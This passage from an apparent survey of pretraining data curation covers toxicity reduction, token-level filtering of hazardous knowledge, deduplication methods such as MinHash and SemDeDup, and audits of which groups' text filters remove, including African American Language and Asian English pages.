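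They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. Steering shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model further to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. The table shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the last column shows the model's error on ordinary web text.

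| Training text | Clean-up method | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
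| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any detoxification, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4. After DPO, it was much less toxic than the C4-only model. For steering, the fair comparison is between models with similar prediction error, because stronger steering always reduces toxicity but damages the model. The 4chan model with weak steering beat the C4-only model with medium steering on ToxiGen, matched it on RealToxicityPrompts and was damaged less. At the next level of steering, the 4chan model was far better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

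Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E ranges from 0 for a fully separate concept to 1 for one that shares its direction with another. Steering along a heavily entangled direction also affects the other concepts that share it. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activations slightly more accurately after training on 4chan.

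Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data came from 4chan, and adding more made them more toxic. The models were small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, so that figure may not hold for large ones. A developer who added toxic text and released the pre-trained model without any clean-up would also be releasing a more toxic model. The experiment is a good argument against removing all toxic text, but it doesn't show that a typical web corpus contains too little.

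### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some recent filters target information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making biological weapons. Later training can teach a model to refuse questions about it, but the information stays in the model, and users can often recover it with clever prompts or a little retraining. Much less can be recovered from a model that was never trained on the material. In a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents withstood about ten times as much retraining meant to restore the information as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

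Dangerous and harmless information often appear in the same document. Suppose a 1,000-token article on the history of a disease has 50 tokens of dangerous detail. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete the 950 harmless tokens or keep the 50 dangerous ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether removing only the unwanted tokens would work better. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

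The researchers labelled the tokens using an existing language model whose internal activity others had broken down into thousands of recognisable features. They selected about 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels with less computation. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because words like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

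They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model is never exposed to them.

In tests that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 as much computation as the largest model to predict medical text as badly as that model did after document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 as much to predict it as badly as the model did after token removal.

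The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores on physics, mathematics and the humanities barely changed, but token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology questions. This loss of harmless related knowledge seems modest. Removing medicine itself would be a huge loss in a real model. A developer who filtered out dangerous virology would also lose useful knowledge, though on a smaller scale, because much of that virology also helps people make vaccines.

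Token removal was also harder to undo by retraining. Rathi and Radford compared their models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase that knowledge. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to regain the knowledge as the unlearned model did, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

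Unlike the toxicity studies, this one found that filtering could make a model easier to control. After some training to refuse health questions, the token-removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas toxic language mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way. But the same mechanism made the filtered models worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily allow questions about one and block the other.

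When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in classifier errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter catches nearly everything can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text and weakens the model on other subjects.

Larger models may learn dangerous skills from the few examples that filters miss. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still use dangerous material that a user placed in its prompt. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They also suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted researchers a complete one. The developer could make the complete model at a reasonable cost by adding the missing knowledge to the filtered one.

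## Removing duplicates

A developer may delete a page that passes every filter if the corpus already contains a copy of it. Copies are common because news sites run the same agency report, shops fill one template with thousands of product names, and Common Crawl downloads many pages again for each new snapshot. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's builders had already removed some duplicates.

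Duplicates waste computation during training and distort testing. The wedding passage occurred another 61 times in the text set aside for testing C4 models, and 4.6% of the documents in that test set had a near-copy in the training data. A model can do well on such documents just by having memorised them.

To measure memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. A token counted as memorised if it was part of a 50-token run that matched the training data exactly. After one epoch, 1.93% of tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were memorised, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the model trained without repeated passages. Neither kind of deduplication made the models worse at predicting new text.

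Memorisation is also a privacy risk, because an attacker can generate a lot of text with a model and search it for personal details. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. They also generated a million texts with each of two models trained by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, or 95% fewer.

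Some risk remains after deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorisation but notes that any method fast enough for a huge corpus will miss some copies. A medical record that occurs only once also stays in the corpus.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method computes a number, called a hash, from all the characters in each document. Identical documents have identical hashes, so a program can find exact copies among billions of pages without comparing the texts. But two pages that differ only in a date have different hashes, so the method misses near-copies.

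Some pipelines save memory with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which text has already appeared but sometimes flags new text as a duplicate. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline run on two Common Crawl snapshots, reports that raising the permitted rate of false matches to one in a thousand sped up the process and kept the same 944 gigabytes. At an even higher rate, the pipeline began to delete unique text.

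Finding repeated passages inside otherwise different pages takes more work. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long text and sorted every position in that text alphabetically by what follows it. This puts copies of a passage next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. They could then find every passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once in a single scan of the list. Such passages made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in a collection of news articles. Lee and colleagues warn that this method could delete the attribution from a text and leave the rest, because the same credit line often appears on many pages.

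Sorting a whole web corpus is expensive, so developers usually split it into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculated the effect of deleting every copy of a passage that shares a shard with another copy. If C copies fall at random into N shards, each copy survives with probability

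(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

With 20 shards, each copy of a passage that occurs twice has a 95% chance of surviving. A passage that occurs 200 times almost always disappears completely, because the expected number of surviving copies is 200 × 0.95^199, or less than 0.01.

Deleting common passages is usually harmless, but rarer repeats are often worth keeping. Wang and colleagues counted how often each line occurred in a corpus that had already been through document-level deduplication. Lines with two to four copies made up 21.8% of the text, and lines with more than 20 copies made up 11.1%. In the samples they read, the most common lines were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and other boilerplate, while the rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. They therefore kept more copies of short or rarely repeated passages than of long or common ones. Of the methods they compared, this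 one produced the models with the best overall scores.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash finds documents that are nearly the same by comparing short numerical signatures. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used it as follows:

1. List every run of five consecutive words in a document (its 5-grams).
2. Turn each 5-gram into a number with a hash function, and keep the smallest number. Repeat with 112 different hash functions to get a signature of 112 numbers.
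3. Divide the signature into 14 groups of 8 numbers.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group.
5. Put duplicates into clusters and keep one document from each, chosen at random.

The smallest numbers reveal how similar two documents are. Let s be their similarity, meaning the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two together. A hash function in effect shuffles all these 5-grams into a random order. The two documents have the same smallest number only if the 5-gram that comes first is in both of them, which has probability s. All 8 numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s⁸, and the chance that at least one of the 14 groups agrees is

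1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 groups agrees is about 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, so the method detects the pair 77% of the time.

Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which gives a much sharper cutoff.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 groups of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
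| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

Penedo and colleagues accepted the less sharp cutoff because computing and storing 9,000 numbers per document takes far more resources. As a result, their method sometimes deletes a page that is only half the same as another.

A second check can catch some of these mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared each matching pair word by word and required an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has a similar check, but its developers still accept some false matches so that it runs faster.

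### How chains and templates merge different pages

If documents A and B both match C, the clustering step puts all three in one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. Suppose a local history page changes a little every month. Each version closely resembles the one before, but after ten years the page might share no sentences with the original. Deduplication across all the snapshots can link every version into one cluster and keep only one of them.

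Templates cause a similar problem. In an invented collection of thousands of court forms, each form has 1,000 different 5-grams, 800 from the template and 200 that occur only on that form. Any two forms share 800 of their combined 1,200 different 5-grams, a similarity of 0.67, and have only a 43% chance of matching.

The pipeline still deletes most of the forms. All 8 numbers in a given group come from the template with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. When this happens in the same group for two forms, their numbers in that group are identical and the forms match. With thousands of forms, nearly every form with such a group has another to match. A form has no match only if none of its 14 groups comes entirely from the template, and the probability of that is (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁴, or 8%. The other 92% of the forms end up in one cluster, and the pipeline keeps one of them. The 200 unique 5-grams on each deleted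 form might contain the names, facts and amounts in a case.

### FineWeb's experiment

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would produce better models. After language detection and basic cleaning, they had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first deduplicated globally, meaning across all the snapshots. Working from newest to oldest, they removed pages that matched pages in newer snapshots. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots.

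A model trained on 350 billion tokens of the deduplicated data was hardly better than one trained on data without deduplication, and it scored far below a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus.

To find out why, they took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the text that global deduplication had kept and another on the text it had removed. The kept text had about 31 billion tokens, and the removed text had about 460 billion, or 171 billion after they removed duplicates within it. (By these counts the process kept about 6% of the snapshot, though the paper gives 10%.) The model trained on the removed text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

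They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page could appear once per snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication on these 20 trillion tokens, and all four made the model worse.

| Additional global rule | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
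| Keep one page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| The same for lines of at least 10 words, then drop pages with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so Common Crawl collects them many times, while much junk appears once and disappears. Suppose 1,000 good pages each appear in 20 snapshots, and 5,000 junk pages each appear in one. Before deduplication, junk makes up 5,000 of 25,000 documents, or 20%. Global deduplication leaves 1,000 good pages and 5,000 junk pages, so junk's share rises to 83%. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves it at 20%.

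Repeated crawling can account for a large share of a corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles deduplicated one snapshot at a time, as FineWeb was. Keeping one article per web address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million. The non-English part fell only from 39 million to 37 million, but it may come from a source that had already been deduplicated globally, so the difference is weak evidence about the languages themselves.

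The number of copies is only a rough sign of quality. *Olmo 3* treats a higher count as a weak sign of a better page. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues grouped pages by number of copies and measured what share of each group their cleaning rules rejected. In most of the languages they examined, the share was above average both for pages with no copies and for pages with the most copies, which are often spam or boilerplate. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing enormous clusters, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 pages can do harm.

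The 2013 test is weaker evidence against global deduplication than it seems, because the process began with the newest snapshot and many of the good pages it removed from 2013 still had a copy in a later one. The stronger evidence is that the model trained on a random sample of the remaining 4 trillion tokens was hardly better than the one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

That test had a weakness of its own, since small training runs hide the harm from duplicates. A page that appears 96 times in a 20-trillion-token corpus appears on average fewer than twice in a 350-billion-token sample, but a model trained on the whole corpus would process it 96 times. Penedo and colleagues illustrated this problem with a simulation. The test's result is therefore a better guide for short training runs than for very long ones.

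### Where global deduplication helped

Other developers deduplicate globally and report gains. *BaichuanSEED* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese and English model whose data pipeline removed 88% of the tokens in its Common Crawl data. In a test on 2-billion-parameter models trained on equal numbers of tokens, the pipeline reduced prediction error on new text by 4.15% in Chinese and 0.66% in English, compared with no deduplication.

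This doesn't contradict the FineWeb result. Dong and colleagues did not compare their method with deduplicating each snapshot separately, and they measured prediction error, while Penedo and colleagues used benchmark scores. Dong and colleagues also filtered out advertisements and other junk, which may account for some of the gain.

Penedo and colleagues switched to global deduplication for FineWeb2, applying it separately to each language. This generally improved scores, but the gain varied a lot between languages and had no clear relation to how much text a language had. They recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates so that training could repeat some pages, as a later section explains. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, also describes global deduplication followed by deliberate repetition. Its developers wanted to choose how often training repeated a page, rather than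 leave that to the number of copies on the web.

Deduplication across snapshots seems especially useful for a narrow subject. *Primus* (2025) describes a cybersecurity corpus drawn from FineWeb. Deduplication cut the text that a classifier had rated highly relevant from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text did much better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on an equal amount of text with the duplicates left in. Because a classifier had already selected this text, it probably contained few junk pages whose share would grow once the duplicates were removed.

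That suggests the results differ because global deduplication is safer after a good filter has removed the junk that occurs only once. None of these experiments tested this directly by deduplicating the same corpus both before and after strict filtering.

### Deduplication by meaning

MinHash won't match two product pages that describe the same shoe in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing meaning instead. The method computes embeddings of the documents or images, which places similar items close together, and sorts these into thousands of clusters. It measures similarity only between pairs in the same cluster, because comparing every pair in the dataset would take too long. Among items whose similarity to each other is above a chosen threshold, it keeps the one furthest from the cluster's centre.

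They tested it on 440 million images with captions, including about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag in one cluster. Removing half the dataset halved the training time and lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 68.7% to 68.3%, while the average over 24 tests rose slightly. But results on individual tests varied widely. When they removed 37% of the data, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits and fell by 6.4 points on satellite photographs.

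The benefits for text were smaller. On C4, models trained on the deduplicated text could reach the original model's prediction error with 10% to 15% less computation. Much of the deleted text came from templates in which only a place or name changed. At looser settings, the method also removed Nike shoe advertisements that did not share a template.

The result of deduplication depends heavily on the cutoff. *CuraWeb* reports that a fixed cutoff deletes too much near the boundary and that a softer rule preserved many more technical documents.

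More capable models may have a stronger reason to avoid text with the same meaning. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how training on a document would change a model's parameters. For weaker models, an English text and its translation into Chinese, French or German produced quite different changes. For stronger models, the changes were more alike. They propose that n documents are worth roughly this many independent ones:

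n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

Here K is the number of different meanings in the corpus, and ρ is the share of the training signal that depends on meaning rather than wording. Suppose 10 billion documents express 1 billion meanings. If ρ is 0.1, the corpus is equivalent to about 5 billion independent documents. If a stronger model has a ρ of 0.5, the corpus is equivalent to only about 1.7 billion.

This only weakly supports deleting translations. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test the effect directly, so they used exact repeats instead, which they describe as a worst case. A model also learns Welsh from a Welsh translation of an English article, even if the translation adds few facts about the world.

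### Whose pictures disappear

Deduplication by meaning can also change who appears in a dataset. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, trained image-text models on a similar collection before and after SemDeDup had removed half of it. Scores on six standard tests changed by less than one percentage point. They then measured how much the models' accuracy in recognising people's occupations and other roles in photographs differed between groups.

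The researchers also tested their own variant, FairDeDup. It uses a list of descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. From each set of near-identical images, it keeps the one that best matches the description least represented among the images kept so far.

| Accuracy gap, in percentage points | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine people, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
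| The same, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| The same, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| The same, worst category | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older people, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| The same, worst category | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened the gender gap, narrowed the age gaps, and had mixed effects for skin tone. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in every row except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. The table has no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

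The models also searched a set of face photographs for matches to descriptions such as "a smart person". With the full training data, the most underrepresented racial group's share of the top 1,000 results was roughly 58% of its share of the photographs. The figure was 56% after SemDeDup and 60% after FairDeDup.

To check whether SemDeDup removes more images of minorities, Slyman and colleagues ran it on photographs with demographic labels. The share showing people who were not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup, and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. SemDeDup also lowered the shares for people with darker skin and people who were not middle-aged, each by about one point. These small but consistent shifts probably depend on the embedding model, which may place pictures of some groups closer together than others. The same could happen to dialects or small languages in text, but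 neither paper tested for it.

### Rare variants, templates and small languages

Near-copies sometimes differ in an important detail. Suppose two versions of a 500-word legal page differ only in whether one clause contains "may" or "must". Each version has 496 5-grams, and the changed word affects five of them. If no 5-gram repeats, the versions share 491 of 501 different 5-grams, a similarity of 0.98, so MinHash will almost certainly match them. Which version is kept depends on the pipeline.

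| Pipeline | Which near-copy it keeps |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | A random one |
| *Olmo 3* | The most recently crawled |
| *K2-V2* | One from a curated source if there is one, otherwise the newer one |
| *BaichuanSEED* | The longest |
| Beam | The one ranked highest by source and quality |

Keeping the newest version of a document makes sense for a law that has changed, but it removes the earlier wording that a legal historian would need. Keeping the longest version may preserve the copy of an article with the most advertising around it.

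Differences between numbers are especially easy to lose. Wang and colleagues replace numbers with a placeholder before matching passages of ordinary text, and one line rule rejected for FineWeb treated every number as zero. This catches templates that differ only in a date or price, but it also makes an instruction to take 5 mg of a drug identical to one to take 50 mg.

It is unclear how much legal and medical text deduplication removes. None of the studies in this section gives a retention rate for contracts, court records or medical leaflets, or tests whether a model has lost the details that varied between copies. Lee and colleagues say they did not focus on the nature of the removed text, and Penedo and colleagues judged their methods by benchmark scores.

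Removing duplicates could raise or lower a small language's share of a corpus. Suppose a language makes up 1% of the corpus and each of its pages appears only once, while pages in other languages appear four times on average. Keeping one copy of everything raises the language's share to 3.9%. But if most of its text consists of the same Bible chapters on many websites, its share will fall. That might still leave a better corpus, since the remaining text would be more varied.

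FineWeb2's tests don't settle this, because they covered only nine languages and measured scores, not whose pages were removed. Deduplicating each language separately at least prevents a page from being deleted as a copy of its translation.

Developers can make these losses measurable by keeping the duplicates. Vinagre and colleagues' software for their European Portuguese corpus can optionally keep every copy and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. An auditor could then compare deletion rates for different kinds of text, and a developer could restore a variant that the pipeline would otherwise have discarded.

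## Measuring whose text is removed

An auditor can't tell from a finished corpus whose text the pipeline deleted. If a dialect makes up 0.01% of the documents, the filters may have removed most of its pages, or people may rarely write it on the web. To find out which, the auditor also needs the deleted text, or at least a random sample of it.

### How to run an audit

1. Draw a random sample of pages before any filtering and run the pipeline on it. Save every deleted page, the step that deleted it and the score it received.
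2. Link each page to a group, for example through the author's self-description, a dialect detector or place names. Have people check a sample of these labels.
3. At each step, divide the group's retention rate by everyone else's.
4. Read samples of the deleted and kept pages from each group.
5. Train one model on the kept text and another on the same amount of deleted text, and compare them on tests that matter to the group.

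Deduplication has to be measured separately. A small sample leaves out most copies of a page, so the developer has to use the full run to record which copies deduplication removes.

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 pages from one group and 20,000 from everyone else. All the counts in this table are invented.

| Step | Group's pages kept | Other pages kept | Ratio of rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
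| Language detection | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) | 19,000 of 20,000 (95%) | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Cleaning rules | 1,190 of 1,700 (70%) | 13,680 of 19,000 (72%) | 0.97 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Quality classifier | 119 of 1,190 (10%) | 2,052 of 13,680 (15%) | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Whole pipeline | 119 of 2,000 (6.0%) | 2,052 of 20,000 (10.3%) | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.69 |

The intervals come from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. If a filter keeps a of the group's n pages and b of the other m pages, this is

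SE = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

The lower end of the interval is the ratio divided by e^(1.96·SE), and the upper end is the ratio multiplied by it. For the whole pipeline, SE is 0.091 and e^(1.96·SE) is 1.196, so the interval runs from 0.58 / 1.196 to 0.58 × 1.196.

This pipeline cuts the group's odds by 42%, according to the share formula from the first section. The classifier accounts for most of this reduction, although its gap of 5 percentage points is half the language detector's. The interval for the cleaning rules just reaches 1, so we can't conclude from this sample that they affect the group differently.

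The formula assumes that pages are independent, but pages from one website often pass or fail together. If each site supplied 10 pages and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. The interval for the whole pipeline would then run from 0.38 to 0.88. Sampling one page per website avoids this problem.

Small groups may also need extra sampling. Stranisci and colleagues started with about 103,000 web pages and 17 world regions, but left seven regions out of the main analysis because they had fewer than 50 usable sentences each.

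### What website owners say about themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) linked ordinary web pages to their creators. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots for addresses containing terms such as "about-me" or "bio" and collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites. They took one other page at random from each site and tested ten filters on those pages.

With this design, the group label comes from a different page than the one the filter scores. A dialect detector lacks this advantage, because the words that lead it to label a page as AAL can also cause a filter to delete the page.

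The team sorted the self-descriptions into 50 topics and trained a model to find roles in sentences such as "I am a designer". They used place names to assign a country to 6.5 million sites, and these labels were 91% accurate in a manual check. They left out race and gender, which people state less often on such pages.

One of the ten filters was the set of Gopher cleaning rules. The table shows the groups that lost the smallest and largest shares of their pages. The last column gives the lower retention rate divided by the higher one.

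| Grouping | Smallest share removed | Largest share removed | Ratio of retention rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% | 0.65 |
| Role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewelry designer, 42% | 0.69 |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% | 0.93 |

A site's topic mattered far more than where its owner lives. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the topics that filters often removed, they found many lists of product names and specifications, from sites that had probably relied on pictures. Sites about photography and art also tended to score poorly. A text filter can therefore remove much of the work of people who communicate mainly through images.

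The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Nearly all the other filters also removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. The team had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors, but the organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

Lucy and colleagues tested two cutoffs for the filters that give scores. One kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page, the first cutoff would keep about 10% of each group's pages and the second would remove about 10%.

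The quality classifiers removed some groups' pages more often than others'. With the strict cutoff, a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 32% of pages from news and media sites and 43% of those from game developers. With the loose cutoff, a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of real estate agents'. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

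What a filter removes depends on its scoring method as well as its reference set. Two of the filters were trained on Wikipedia. One was a classifier, and the other scored each page by how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicted it. Their rankings of the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38, so a developer who reports only that a filter "uses Wikipedia" discloses little about what it removes.

### English from outside the English-speaking countries

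Region had a larger effect on language detection. With the loose cutoff, the detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. This is partly because 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites were about equipment, a topic whose pages tend to score poorly. But all four detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, length and whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation.

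The team read the paragraphs that the detectors had labelled as non-English and found two kinds. Some were English paragraphs full of names of products, people or places. Others really were in another language, because the page mixed languages or offered a translation. A whole-page filter also deletes the English on such pages. Scoring each paragraph separately would save much of it, but would still lose the English paragraphs that the detector mislabels.

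These results probably understate the problem. The team included only pages that fastText had already given an English score above 0.5, so the study left out the English pages that detectors handle worst. They also tested each filter separately, so the results don't show the combined effect of several filters.

### African American Language in 12 corpora

*Data Caricatures* instead measures a dialect in finished corpora. The researchers ran a dialect detector, which was trained on tweets, on eight complete corpora and samples of four larger ones. The table shows some of the results.

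| Corpus | Documents that the detector labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The top figure is uncertain. The study reports a margin of 0.09 percentage points, but its own counts (684,099 of 176 million sampled documents) give 0.39%.

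Corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so most of these differences can't be attributed to filtering alone. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a better comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is FineWeb filtered by an educational classifier. The AAL share fell from about 0.03% to 0.0009%, which means the classifier kept AAL-labelled documents at roughly a thirtieth of the rate for other documents.

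The team also tested 16 filters on text from RedPajama-v2, using equal numbers of documents that the detector had confidently labelled as AAL and as mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters, including some for language and toxicity, gave the mainstream documents higher average scores. The study plots these gaps in standard deviations, which show which group scored higher on each filter but not how many documents a given cutoff would delete.

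Length may explain part of the gap. The AAL documents were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher with nearly every filter they tested. Comparing documents of similar length would show how much of the gap remains.

Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as the reference set. One possible reason is that the detector often labels a page as AAL because it names hip hop artists, and Wikipedia has a lot of text about musicians. In *AboutMe*, the Wikipedia classifier also gave high scores to sites about music. If this explanation is right, these filters favour text about music and may do nothing for people who write in AAL about other subjects.

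Filters also score some kinds of AAL higher than others. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations above tweets or hip hop lyrics, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so even a filter that favours them has little of this text to keep.

### When the group label is wrong

The detector is the weakest part of the study. Three native speakers of AAL, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, checked a sample of the C4 texts it had labelled.

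| Detector's probability of AAL | C4 texts in this range | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. One was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL. The five ranges cover only about 60,000 of the 280,604 texts in C4 that the detector labelled as AAL. Most of the labelled texts must therefore have had a probability below 0.5, and nobody checked those.

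A stricter threshold therefore doesn't solve the problem. The test of 16 filters used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 only about 30% of such texts had AAL features. The figure for RedPajama-v2 may differ.

Errors like these can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. If p is the share of labelled texts that really belong to the group, and w is the retention rate of the mislabelled ones, the group's true retention rate is

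r = (measured rate − (1 − p)·w) / p

Suppose a filter keeps 40% of mainstream texts and 30% of texts labelled AAL, but only 30% of the AAL labels are correct. If the filter keeps mislabelled texts at the mainstream rate of 40%, it keeps (0.30 − 0.70 × 0.40) / 0.30, or about 7%, of the texts that are really AAL. If the mislabelled texts are mostly keyword lists and the filter keeps 20% of them, it keeps about 53% of the real AAL texts and so favours AAL. The measured 30% is consistent with both cases, so an auditor has to run the filter on texts whose labels people have checked.

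The transcripts in the second experiment are valuable because they come from recordings of known AAL speakers, so their labels don't depend on the detector. But the experiment compares them only with other AAL sources. A fair test of dialect would add transcripts of similar conversations in mainstream English.

### What kind of text is kept

A group can keep its share of a corpus and still be badly represented. Annotators for *Data Caricatures* judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-generated, while others were forum posts or company advertising that imitated AAL, often exaggerating its features. At least 12% of the documents labelled AAL shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of the culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from them would poorly reflect how most speakers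 talk.

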